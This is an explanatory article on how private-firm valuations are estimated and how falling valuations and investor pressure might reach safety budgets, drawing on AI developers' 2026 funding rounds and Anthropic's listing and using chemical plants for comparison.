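# How investor pressure and changes in valuation affect safety spending at private firms

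## Private firms, their shareholders and what safety costs

A private firm is a company whose shares do not trade on a public stock exchange. Its owners are usually its founders, some of its employees, and outside shareholders. The shares have no daily market price, so the firm's value is an estimate that is revised only occasionally, mostly when the firm sells new shares. Several developers of the most capable AI systems are private firms, and so are many companies that run chemical plants. These firms spend money to prevent accidents. The worry is that a fall in a firm's estimated value could lead its managers to spend less on safety or release a product sooner.

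### How a private firm raises money and how investors get it back

A firm that spends more than it earns can borrow, but lenders want interest on fixed dates, so young firms mostly sell shares instead. They do this in funding rounds. The firm creates new shares and sells them to a group of investors at one negotiated price. That price multiplied by all the firm's shares gives the headline valuation, the number that reaches the newspapers. Some reports count the new money in that number (a post-money valuation) and others leave it out (a pre-money valuation). The arithmetic is short:

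post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

new investors' share of the firm = new money ÷ post-money valuation

The French AI developer Mistral announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it had raised €3 billion at a post-money valuation of more than €21 billion. That means it was valued at a little over €18 billion before the investment, and the investors received about 14% of the company.

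In a funding round, existing shareholders keep their shares but own a smaller fraction of the company, which investors call dilution. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, raised 105.5 billion yuan at a post-money valuation of 615.5 billion, and its registered capital rose 21.1%, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. Founder Liang Wenfeng's stake fell from 81.65% to 67.4%, according to registry filings reported in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). Dividing 81.65 by 1.211 gives 67.4, so dilution accounts for the whole drop and Liang need not have sold any shares.

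Outside shareholders are a mixed group and do not all want the same thing. Mistral's include venture funds (which pool other people's money and buy into young firms), the chip maker Nvidia, the electronics company Samsung, banks, and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg. World Journal found that, among DeepSeek's new investors, industrial companies mostly hoped to use the technology in their own businesses, while financial institutions cared more about valuation and expected return.

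A firm that loses money rarely pays dividends, so its shareholders profit by selling their shares. Sometimes another company buys the whole firm, and some shareholders may have a liquidation preference, the right to a set sum before the others get anything. Sometimes the firm organises a tender offer, in which employees and early investors sell existing shares at a set price, and the cash goes to them, not to the firm. The largest firms tend to aim for an initial public offering (IPO), which lists the shares on a stock market where anyone can trade them. Timing matters to these owners as well as price, because a venture fund usually has to return its investors' money after about ten years.

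Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires for a public listing, on 26 October 2026. On 10 November its executives began a roadshow, a series of sales meetings with large investors, and the company proposed a range of $70 to $78 a share, as Kiplinger (2026) reported. Demand raised the final price to $83. The company sold 980 million shares and raised $81.3 billion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*. Early holders could not sell all their shares at once. Joel Shulman, who runs the investment firm ERShares, told Kiplinger that certain insiders other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and more on a schedule over the following year. He thought even these terms were too generous and stayed out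 of the offering.

### Valuation, cash and control

When a private firm's valuation falls, it keeps the cash it has but must give up a larger share of the company to raise the same amount. In October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, cut the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion before new money, Mint reported. At the lower valuation, OpenAI would have to give up about 1.6% of the company to raise $20 billion, instead of 1.4%. That is a small loss for a firm of its size, and it matters much less than whether investors are willing to invest at all.

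A rising valuation can produce a loss on paper. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026), Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge on financial instruments that convert into shares. The company had become more valuable, so the shares it owed those investors were worth more. It spent no cash on the charge, and its operating loss, the gap between revenue and the cost of running the business, was $693 million.

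A firm's cash and losses determine how long it can operate without new investors. A firm with $60 billion in the bank that loses $3 billion a month can last twenty months, whatever its headline valuation. By this measure, the two largest independent developers were in very different positions in late 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz closely read the parts of Anthropic's prospectus that he thought relevant, and in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) he counted $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand before the IPO. OpenAI was using up billions of dollars a month, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting.

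A large investment does not always give an investor much control. DeepSeek gave most of its outside investors no votes, with an exception for national-level state funds, and World Journal reported that investors had almost no room to bargain over terms and saw only limited information. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's special class of shares as letting the founders largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay. What shareholders can demand depends on their votes, board seats and contracts, which differ from firm to firm.

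### What counts as safety spending

Safety spending is the money, staff and computing power that a firm uses, and the delay it accepts, to lower the chance or size of harm. Chemical plant operators have done this for much longer than AI developers have, though in different proportions.

| Part | At an AI developer | At a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Fees for outside specialists who try to break a model's safeguards | A new pipe in place of a corroded one that has not leaked yet |
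| Staff | Researchers who look for deceptive behaviour in models | A second operator on the night shift |
| Computing power | Chips that run safety tests when they could be serving customers | Simulations of how a toxic gas would drift over nearby houses |
| Delay | A training run that waits for better security | A reactor that stays shut until inspectors have finished |

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, The Indian Express reported. Computing power is an AI developer's largest expense. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue. A chemical plant spends little on computing, and its nearest equivalent is probably production capacity, such as a reactor that operators run below its maximum rate.

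That total also helps to explain why outsiders have trouble finding safety spending in a firm's accounts. A firm can use the same chips to test a model for dangerous behaviour and to answer customers' questions. If a developer with Anthropic's computing bill spent 1% of it on safety tests, that would be about $90 million in half a year. Managers could double that sum or cut it to zero, and an outsider would put the change in the total down to ordinary variation. Safety staff are just as hard to count, since an engineer who stops a model from inventing facts makes it both safer and easier to sell. The cost of delay is the hardest to trace, because accountants record what a firm earned and spent, not the revenue it lost by releasing a product a month late.

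The benefit is even harder to demonstrate, because it is an accident that doesn't happen. A chemical plant might have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would cost $2 billion. A new safety system that halves that chance for $600,000 a year would prevent an average of $1 million of damage a year, so it is worth buying, at least if the owner would bear the whole loss. But the chance of ten years without an explosion is 99.0% without the system and 99.5% with it, so ten such years would give an investor almost no evidence that the system works. The $6 million spent on it would still appear in the accounts. An AI developer is in a worse position, because nobody has a reliable estimate of its yearly chance of an accident.

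A firm that sells shares may therefore prefer to say little about what safety costs it. One critic, Mowshowitz, thought that Anthropic's prospectus played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices to avoid them. But in the same document, Anthropic told buyers about the delayed training run and warned them that the technology could pose existential risks to humanity.

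### Which AI developers are private in December 2026

OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 and planned to list that year, but by 1 December it was aiming for the first half of 2027, according to Exame. Its latest funding round was still open, and OpenAI had lowered its target from $30 billion in September to at most $20 billion. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, put the amount raised by 6 November at $11 billion.

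Two of its main American rivals went public during the year. SpaceX, the rocket company that now includes xAI and its Grok models, listed in June. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Google and Meta, which also build leading models, have been listed for years. The Chinese firms Z.AI and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January, according to The Straits Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026).

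Mistral remains private. Boursorama's *"Un projet personnel de Macron" ?* (2026) reported that its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told an audience in California on 17 November that the company would not list in 2026 but was preparing to. DeepSeek, also private, is preparing for a possible listing in 2027. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, has closed what it intends to be its last private round, at about $50 billion, and hopes to list in Hong Kong early in 2027. StepFun had similar plans but halted them after China's anti-corruption agency opened an investigation into the Shanghai party chief, whose city had backed the firm, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Chinese AI firms halt IPO plans after Shanghai party chief's downfall*. Evidently, a private firm's plans to list can fail for reasons that have little to do with its own business.

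Investors have also put high valuations on younger laboratories. Safe Superintelligence is reportedly valued at $32 billion and Thinking Machines Lab at $12 billion, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Both were founded by former OpenAI executives. Nvidia-backed Reflection AI has held talks about raising money at a $25 billion valuation, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026). Singh cites a count by The Economist of 29 such laboratories, fewer than 35% of which had released a commercial product. A laboratory with no product depends entirely on its investors' money, so these small firms may be more exposed than OpenAI to a change in investor sentiment.

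When a company lists its shares, outsiders can see how their price changes. Anthropic's fell 8.5% on their second day of trading. OpenAI had no public share price, but investors could still compare it with Anthropic. *Anthropic-Aktie als Massstab* (finanzen.ch, 2026) reports that one investor in both companies thought their valuations should differ by more than 20% and considered OpenAI the biggest loser from Anthropic's listing.

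### From a lower valuation to a higher risk

The argument that a falling valuation endangers safety runs as follows:

1. An estimate of the firm's value falls.
2. Money becomes scarcer, or shareholders press the managers harder.
3. The managers change a budget or a date.
4. The risk of harm changes.

Each link can fail. A lower valuation does not make money scarce for a firm that already has plenty, and Anthropic had enough cash to go a long time without new investors. Shareholders without votes, like most of DeepSeek's, have little power to press a firm. Investors' reluctance can also cause a lower valuation, rather than result from it. OpenAI lowered its price because demand was weak, and demand stayed weak afterwards. An adviser to wealthy clients said that none of them wanted to take part, which had not happened before in a round for an AI laboratory, finanzen.ch reported. The lower price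 did not make this a down round, which is a sale at a lower share price than the one before. OpenAI's March round had valued the company at $852 billion.

Managers who run short of money can cut many things besides safety. OpenAI, for example, could scale back its plans for robotics or chips. It could also borrow, though probably at a higher interest rate because it has no credit rating from a major agency. Outsiders can easily misread why a company has changed a planned date. According to Mint, OpenAI said that it had put off its listing to concentrate on safety, but a sceptic might answer that investors were losing interest anyway. The timing only partly supports the sceptic, because the finance chief told employees in August that the company would be public in 2027, and OpenAI cut its target valuation two months after that. The two motives could both have played a part, and delaying a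 listing is different from delaying the release of a model.

The effect on risk is uncertain even when managers do change a safety budget. A plant could save as much by dropping duplicate paperwork, which adds no risk, as by skipping maintenance of its relief valves, which may add a lot. Extra weeks before a release help only if somebody uses them to find and fix faults. A high valuation may also increase risk, because a firm with a lot of new money can train larger models sooner. Harm can come years after the cut that made it more likely, when the valuation has recovered and the managers who made the cut have left.

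## How the value of a private firm is estimated

Most private firms have several estimates of their value at once. Investors negotiate one when they buy shares, fund managers record another in their accounts, and appraisers produce a third for tax purposes. Their methods differ, so one estimate can fall while another rises. Anthropic is a good test case because its listing in November 2026 let anyone compare the earlier estimates with a market price.

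### Prices, comparisons and forecasts

The simplest estimate is the headline valuation, which multiplies the price per share in the firm's latest share sale by its total number of shares. It is based on a price that investors actually paid, but that price may be many months old, and the calculation treats every share as if it were identical to the ones sold.

A firm's estimated value also depends on which shares are counted. Some reports count only existing shares (shares outstanding), while others add shares the firm has promised to employees and other parties (a fully diluted count). At $91.24 a share, Anthropic was worth $1.2 trillion based on shares outstanding and about $1.7 trillion on a fully diluted basis, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*.

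Mixing the two counts leads to mistakes. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) compared Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in its May funding round with the $1.02 trillion it would be worth at the top of its proposed price range, which is 6% higher. The price per share was 32% higher, at $78 compared with the $58.90 investors paid in May. The May valuation works out at about 16.4 billion shares, while International Business Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range* gives about 13.1 billion outstanding after the offering. Prices per share, adjusted for any splits, are safer to compare than valuations.

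An appraiser can also divide the market value of a listed firm in the same business by its yearly sales, then apply that ratio to the private firm. Dina (2026) noted in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* that Anthropic was worth roughly 40 times its sales over the previous twelve months on 24 November. At that ratio, a private laboratory with $2 billion of sales would be worth $80 billion. Five days earlier, when Anthropic briefly touched $2 trillion, the ratio was about 53, which would have valued the same laboratory at $107 billion even if nothing about it changed between the two dates. Appraisers normally adjust the ratio for differences in growth and profit, but the size of the adjustment is a matter of judgement.

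Discounted cash flow ignores other firms' prices and starts from a forecast. The appraiser predicts how much cash the business will produce in each future year, and reduces each sum because later and riskier money is worth less today. If the cash grows at a steady rate forever, the calculation shrinks to one line:

value = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

A firm that will produce $1 billion in cash next year is worth $12.5 billion if the discount rate is 12% and the cash grows 4% a year. If growth is 6%, the firm is worth $16.7 billion, a third more. Forecasting a young firm's cash takes many more steps, and most of the firm's value usually comes from distant years.

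PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, calculated that to accept Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, an investor would have to expect revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40% to 50%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. PitchBook put it at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. If it were below 35%, the estimated value would fall by 70% to 81%. A modest change in one forecast can therefore remove most of a firm's estimated value without changing how much cash the firm has.

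### Why shares in one firm differ in value

Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights, such as a liquidation preference, that the common shares of founders and employees lack. Holders can normally convert preferred shares into common ones, and they do so when the firm sells for enough that an equal split per share pays them more than the preference.

Suppose a firm has 90 million common shares and sells 10 million new preferred shares at $10 each. The headline valuation is 100 million × $10, or $1 billion. The new investors have a right to get their $100 million back before anyone else gets paid. For simplicity, assume that somebody will soon buy the whole firm at one of two equally likely prices.

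| | Buyer pays $1,500 million | Buyer pays $50 million | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each preferred share receives | $15 | $5 | $10 |
| Each common share receives | $15 | $0 | $7.50 |
| All shares together receive | $1,500 million | $50 million | $775 million |

The investors paid a fair price, since a preferred share is worth $10 on average. But a common share is worth only $7.50, so all the shares together are worth $775 million. No one has lied, but the headline valuation is 29% too high because it multiplies the price of a protected share by the total number of shares, most of which are unprotected.

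The same firm could also hide a fall in its value. Suppose its prospects worsen, so that the good outcome is now $1,200 million. A preferred share on the old terms would be worth $8.50. If the firm instead promises new investors one and a half times their money back before others get paid, they receive $15 a share in the good outcome and $5 in the bad one, so they will still pay $10. The headline valuation stays at $1 billion, although the firm's real value has dropped from $775 million to $625 million. Common shareholders, including most employees, bear the whole loss. Someone comparing headline valuations with safety budgets would miss this fall.

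The option-pricing backsolve is a more realistic version of the table. It treats common shares as options. A call option is the right to buy something at a set price, and it pays nothing unless the thing ends up worth more than that price. Common shareholders are in a similar position, because they receive nothing until the preferred shareholders have had their $100 million. An appraiser using the method goes through these steps:

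1. List the sale prices at which the split of the money changes. In the example these are $100 million, where common shareholders begin to receive something, and $1,000 million, where preferred shareholders do better by converting.
2. Write each class of share as a combination of call options on the whole firm.
3. Choose how uncertain the firm's value is (its volatility), how long it will be until a sale or listing, and an interest rate.
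4. Try different values for the whole firm until the model gives the preferred shares the price that investors really paid.
5. Read off the value of the common shares.

If V is the value of the whole firm and C(K) is the value of a call option on it with a set price of K, both in millions of dollars, then:

all preferred shares = V − C(100) + 0.1 × C(1,000)

all common shares = C(100) − 0.1 × C(1,000)

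The 0.1 is the preferred shares' fraction of the total. The two lines add up to V. The appraiser knows the preferred shares cost $100 million and solves the first line backwards for V, which gives the method its name.

With a volatility of 90% a year, five years until a sale and 4% interest, the standard Black-Scholes formula for the options gives a value of about $675 million for the firm and $6.39 for a common share. If the appraiser expects a sale in two years instead of five, these fall to about $525 million and $4.72. The firm's value has less time to grow past the preference, so more of the $10 price must be for protection. Nobody knows the date of a future sale, so two competent appraisers could easily pick different ones.

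An appraiser usually subtracts a further discount from the common shares, called the discount for lack of marketability, because their owners cannot sell them quickly. The appraiser can base it on what an investor would pay for insurance that guaranteed today's price until the shares can be sold. This insurance costs more if the wait is long or the price is volatile. The appraiser can also base the discount on how much less investors pay for shares of listed firms when they are barred from reselling them for a time. A 20% discount would reduce the $6.39 share to $5.11, about half the price in the funding round.

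### What accountants and tax authorities require

The US accounting standard ASC 820 defines fair value as the price that a holder would receive for an asset, or pay to transfer a liability, in an orderly transaction between market participants on the date of the accounts. The standard sorts the evidence for that price into three levels. Level 1 is a quoted price for the identical asset in an active market, such as the price of a share on the Nasdaq. Level 2 is other evidence that outsiders can observe, such as the quoted price of a similar asset. Level 3 covers estimates that depend heavily on inputs nobody can observe, and it includes most holdings in private firms.

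Level 3 gives a holder limited freedom in valuing its shares. If a fund bought its shares at a fair price, its model must reproduce that price on the day of purchase. The fund then updates the model's inputs at each later reporting date, and it may not keep valuing the shares at cost just because none have traded. In practice, though, the fund still starts from the purchase price and needs reasons to depart from it.

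Private firms also get a separate estimate of the value of their common shares for tax reasons. They often pay employees partly in options to buy these shares at a set price. Under section 409A of the US tax code, an employee can owe tax early, plus an additional 20% tax, if that price was below the fair market value of the shares when the firm granted the option. Firms protect employees from this by hiring an independent appraiser to value the shares. The tax authority presumes the appraisal is reasonable for up to twelve months, unless something important happens in the meantime, such as a new funding round.

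A firm benefits from a high valuation in a funding round because it attracts recruits and press coverage, but it benefits from a low valuation in a tax appraisal because employees can then buy their shares more cheaply. A founder can therefore tell a newspaper that the firm's shares are worth $10 and tell the tax authority that they are worth $5 without breaking the rules.

### How far headline valuations exceed fair value

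*Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) is the best-known measurement of the gap. It covers 135 US unicorns, which are private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. Gornall and Strebulaev took the terms of each class of share from legal filings, and used the price and terms of the latest round to estimate what each class was worth. Reported valuations were 48% above fair value on average, and more than 100% above it at 14 of the firms.

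The gap depends on the terms investors have negotiated. In the working-paper version, Gornall and Strebulaev found that 32% of the unicorns gave recent investors the right to be paid before all others, 24% let them block a listing at a low price, and 14% guaranteed them a certain return in an IPO (some firms gave more than one of these rights). Common shares had no such protection, and the headline price overstated their value by 58%. Nearly half of the firms, 65 of the 135, fell below $1 billion once the two professors adjusted for the terms. They thought that even sophisticated insiders badly misunderstood these terms, according to *Exploring the Intricacies of Venture Capital Valuations*, a summary by NBER, the US economics research organisation that circulated the paper.

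The average barely changed between drafts. A July 2017 draft by Gornall and Strebulaev put it at 49%. This offers some reassurance about their calculations but less about their method, which assumes that the latest investors paid a fair price. If those investors were too optimistic, the true values were even lower. The model also needs assumptions about volatility and time, as in the worked example. The sample predates the AI boom, so the 48% should not be applied to OpenAI or Mistral without knowing what their investors negotiated. The figure does show that a headline valuation can be wrong by half even on the day of the round.

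### Stale marks and disagreeing holders

After a funding round closes, shareholders have to estimate the value of their shares without a new price. US mutual funds offer a rare view of these estimates because they publish their holdings, and ordinary savers buy and sell fund shares at prices that depend on the estimates. *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds* (Agarwal, Barber and colleagues, 2023) studied how fund families (companies that run several funds) value the start-ups they own. Its data came from the reports that funds file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to the Kenan Institute's *Taming Unicorns*.

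*Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds* found that fund families differ considerably in how they value their private holdings. In a 2019 version of the paper, the average family updated its valuation of a holding only every 2.5 quarters, then revised it dramatically when the firm held another funding round. Because valuations tend to jump at a new round, the returns of funds that hold the shares are partly predictable. An investor could buy into a fund just before the round and sell just after it, at the expense of those who stayed in. The paper found little evidence that investors did so.

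Suppose the true value of a share drops from $100 to $60 and stays there. One fund moves its mark halfway towards its best estimate of $60 each quarter, because the evidence is uncertain and a large change would be hard to defend to its auditor. It records $80, then $70, then $65. A second fund has no access to the firm's results and keeps its mark near $100 until a new funding round at $60. The first fund's smooth marks and the second fund's stale mark both make the investment look less volatile than it is, and the two funds report different values for the same share on the same day.

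Agarwal and his co-authors tested whether access to information, fear of lawsuits, or a wish to make the fund's performance look better explained how fund families set their marks. The published results fit the first explanation. Families with larger private holdings or better access updated their marks more often when there was no public news, moved less in step with other families, and had smaller jumps in their funds' returns at the next funding round. The 2019 version also contained a result that fits the third explanation. Around funding rounds near the end of the year, when performance rankings matter most, funds near the top of the rankings raised their marks more than lower-ranked funds did. The first explanation could be true of some families and the third of others.

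Holders also differ in how they treat the protections attached to each share. *Do investors overvalue startups?*, a follow-up study by Agarwal, Barber and colleagues, looked at funds that held older, junior shares, whose owners get paid after the holders of newer ones. The funds' reported values were on average 43% above those from a model that accounted for this order of payment. The newest and most senior shares were worth 48% more than the junior ones, yet funds valued the two almost alike. Some funds that owned both kinds reported identical values for them, which implied two values for the whole firm that were 37% apart.

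In the version that Yasuda, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) presented at a workshop, overvaluation was smaller after down rounds and close to an IPO. They thought funds were neglecting the chance of a bad outcome, in which junior holders get less, and giving too much weight to a successful IPO, in which all shares usually convert to common stock. A down round would make the bad outcome harder to ignore. Close to an IPO, the preferences are about to disappear, so treating all shares alike causes little error.

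A stale mark can make a fall in a firm's value appear to come after budget cuts that it actually preceded. Managers watch their own cash and sales, so they may cut spending two or three quarters before a fund records any loss. A researcher comparing marks with budgets could then conclude that the valuation had no effect on spending, or even that the cuts caused the valuation to fall.

### Anthropic's marks against the market

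The news site Protos reconstructed much of Anthropic's share price history from the company's prospectus and other data. All figures below are adjusted for the September 2026 split, in which each share became ten.

| Date in 2026 | Price per share | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|
| February | $25.91 | Funding round (Series G) |
| April | $25.91 | Tender offer |
| May | $58.90 | Funding round (Series H) |
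| After 30 June | about $64 | Value of share grants to employees |
| 30 September | about $71.43 | Board valuation |
| 9 October | $85.10 | Indication on Nasdaq Private Market |
| 18 November | $83.00 | Offering price |
| 19 November | $111.50, then $97.17 | First trade and first close |
| 24 November | $82.78 | Early trading |
| 25 November | $73.85 | Lowest price of the day |
| 3 December | $121.04 | Close |

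The April tender offer is a clear example of a stale price. Employees and founders sold at the price of the February round, and in May new investors paid 2.3 times as much. Anthropic's sales were growing very fast that spring, so some of the increase may reflect information that arrived in the weeks after the tender offer, but probably not all of it does. The sellers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive, so even the people who knew the firm best were willing to sell at the old price.

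Later share valuations changed between funding rounds, as they should. Some time after 30 June, Anthropic's board approved about 91 million share grants with a total value of $5.8 billion, or about $64 each. The $71.43 figure was also calculated from totals. Anthropic matches some of the shares that its employees give to charity, and it recorded a $2 billion expense for matching donations made in August. It settled this with about 28 million non-voting shares, and Protos divided the expense by the number of shares. Because both numbers are rounded, the true figure could be from $69.52 to $73.35. Protos dated it to 30 September, when the quarter closed, but the board may have made the estimate closer to the donations.

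This mark was 21% above the price in the May round, although May's investors had bought preferred shares and the board was valuing common shares after a discount for lack of marketability. On 9 October, Nasdaq Private Market, where investors trade shares of unlisted companies, indicated a price 19% above the board's mark. That difference is not a reliable measure of the discount, because days or weeks had passed between the two estimates and buyers in October knew that a listing was near.

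Private market quotes also have problems. The data vendor Notice.co (2024) reported in June 2024 that Anthropic did not allow direct transfers of its stock, so outsiders could get exposure only through special vehicles that held shares or through contracts for later delivery. Such deals carry extra fees and some risk that the shares never arrive. In late October 2026, Notice was also still displaying an estimate of $908 because it had not adjusted for the split. The adjusted figure was $90.80, about 7% above the Nasdaq Private Market indication.

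Press reports of Anthropic's possible valuation moved quite differently from the recorded prices. In late September, when the board's mark stood near $71, The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reported that the listing could value the company at more than $2 trillion. By 20 October some investors were considering about $1.5 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic logged net loss of over $80 billion in first half* (2026). Anthropic's proposed range in November was at most $1.4 trillion on a fully diluted basis. These figures fell by almost a third in six weeks, although nobody had ever bought shares at a $2 trillion valuation and even the bottom of the proposed range was well above the price in the last round.

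The offering price was itself negotiated. Investors wanted about seven times as many shares as were for sale, Mint reported, and a bank setting the price in such a case can't know what everyone would pay the next day. Trading opened 34% above the offering price. Within five days the shares had fallen below $83 during a wider sell-off in technology stocks. "It is now the real price discovery," the investor Peter Andersen told Reuters, as Dina relayed. He thought the offering, like most, had probably been overpriced.

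That judgement looked wrong in the short run. The shares hit a low of $73.85 on 25 November, then rose for six sessions to a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. They closed that day at $121.04. finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026), a syndicated commentary, pointed out that Anthropic had not yet reported a quarter as a public company and that the rally rested largely on speculation.

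How cautious the board's $71.43 mark looks depends on which price it is compared with. It was 14% below the offering price, 26% below the first close and 41% below the close on 3 December, but only 3% below the low of 25 November. A market price is better evidence than a model in one respect, because investors have put money behind it and can revise their view daily. But this one rose 65% from its low to its high in little more than a week, far more than any plausible change in the company's prospects. Overall, the board's mark seems cautious, as one would expect after a marketability discount, while the October quote of $85.10 was close to the offering price. One company that listed during a boom isn't enough to show whether private marks are usually cautious, and the two studies of start-ups suggest that they are more often too high.

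### How a higher valuation produced a $94.3 billion charge

The paper loss Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026 grew in the third quarter. Its net loss over the first nine months was $104 billion, of which $94.3 billion was a charge for the rising fair value of convertible notes and similar instruments, Observer reported. Its operating loss over the same period was $1.26 billion, according to Boran in *Anthropic's guide on how to lose $104bn by being worth too much*.

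A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares instead of being repaid in cash. Until it converts, it is a debt, and Anthropic had to re-estimate its value for each set of accounts. Before the listing, the shares had no market price, so the resulting charge depended on the same kind of estimate as the board's valuations.

Amazon's notes show how large the effect can be. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter series by Cape Fear Advisors on the company's filings, reports that Amazon put $8 billion into the notes between 2023 and 2025. They convert into a fixed number of shares, about 1.84 billion, so each extra dollar in the estimated share price adds about $1.84 billion to their value. A rise from May's $58.90 to the board's $71.43 would add $23 billion, and Anthropic would record an equal loss. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the shares were worth $136.2 billion at the $74 midpoint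 of the proposed price range and $152.8 billion at the final price of $83.

A similar charge of roughly $34 billion made up most of Anthropic's $42 billion net loss for 2025, The Korea Times reported. By 30 June 2026 the company had accumulated a deficit of $132.9 billion since its founding, and $113.2 billion of that came from changes in fair value, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*. The rise in the company's own value therefore accounted for about 85% of the deficit.

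Mowshowitz said this expense is real in some senses and not in others, and suggested treating the notes as shares already. That seems right for notes that convert into a fixed number of shares. When the share price rises, Amazon's fraction of the company does not grow, and the other owners' shares gain value at the same rate. The accounts record the noteholders' gain as a loss to the company but leave out the gain on everyone else's shares. The cost to the other owners came earlier, when Anthropic agreed to give up so many shares for $8 billion.

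Conversely, if the estimated share price had dropped by $10 before the notes converted, Anthropic would have booked a gain of about $18 billion on Amazon's notes alone. This would have improved its net result in the same quarter that raising money became harder. The operating result excludes these gains and losses. Boran reported that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed the change largely to $5 billion of computing capacity bought on expensive short-term contracts.

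## How a lower valuation reaches the budget

When a mutual fund lowers its valuation of the shares it holds in a private firm, the firm's bank balance stays the same. A lower valuation affects the budget only if it changes what somebody does next. Investors may offer less money in the next funding round or want a larger stake in return. Earlier investors may have a contractual right to extra shares. Lenders who accepted shares as security may ask for some of their money back, and employees who are partly paid in shares may leave.

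### A smaller or dearer funding round

When a firm needs new money, a lower share price hurts it more if the funding round is large relative to the firm.

| Money raised | Valuation before the money | Part of the firm sold |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | 1.6% |
| $20 billion | $426 billion | 4.5% |
| $50 million | $200 million | 20% |
| $50 million | $100 million | 33% |

OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion in late 2026. If its valuation instead fell to $426 billion, half of what it was in March of that year, its existing owners could still raise $20 billion and keep more than 95% of the company. The owners of the small firm would give up a third of theirs.

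Suppose the small firm's founders hold 70% of the shares and each share has one vote. After the round they would have 56% of the votes at the higher valuation but only 47% at the lower one, so they would lose their majority. They could avoid this by raising less. If they refuse to sell more than 20% of the firm, the most they can raise is:

money raised = valuation before the money × 0.2 ÷ 0.8

A firm that sells a 25% stake raises $50 million at a valuation of $200 million but only $25 million at a valuation of $100 million, so a fall from the first to the second means its managers have to plan for $25 million less.

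For the largest firms, the amount that investors will supply matters more than the price they pay. On a $20 billion round, OpenAI's decision to accept a valuation of $1.25 trillion instead of $1.4 trillion would cost its existing owners an extra 0.17% of the company, worth about $2 billion. Its decision to seek $20 billion instead of $30 billion cut $10 billion from the cash it could hope to raise. A lower price ought to attract more investors, but OpenAI's discount did not attract enough of them.

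### OpenAI's autumn 2026 round

In September 2026 OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion before the new money. Two investors later gave Reuters a higher starting figure of $1.5 trillion, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. OpenAI justified its price by pointing to a sharp rise in revenue since July. *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn* (Rai, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Dragoneer presented the deal to the bank's wealthy clients, and that some investors were reluctant to pay that much. Some had already put large sums into AI companies and were tired of being asked for more, while others thought about waiting to see how Anthropic priced its own shares.

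By 23 October OpenAI had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion. It still hoped to raise as much as $30 billion and gave investors until 30 October to commit. The technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 share index fell 3.5% on deadline day and ended the month down 6.65%, its worst month since March 2025. Some investors reduced their planned investments, and OpenAI lowered its target to about $20 billion, Asianet Newsable reported. One OpenAI backer said that the fundraising had started amid enthusiasm for AI but that the market had then reversed sharply.

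Investors had wired OpenAI roughly $11 billion by 6 November, 37% of the original target, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. The first group to pay included the investment firms Coatue and T. Rowe Price. OpenAI was also working with banks to reach wealthy individuals and ordinary savers, and one person involved expected the rest of the money within weeks.

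Six days later CNBC put the total at $15 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. But on 1 December the Financial Times still put it at about $11 billion, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. CNBC's number may include money that investors had promised but not yet paid. OpenAI had given investors more time, and a financial adviser described "lots of arm twisting" with existing shareholders. The round was still open on 1 December, and OpenAI had at least $5 billion, and perhaps $9 billion, left to raise.

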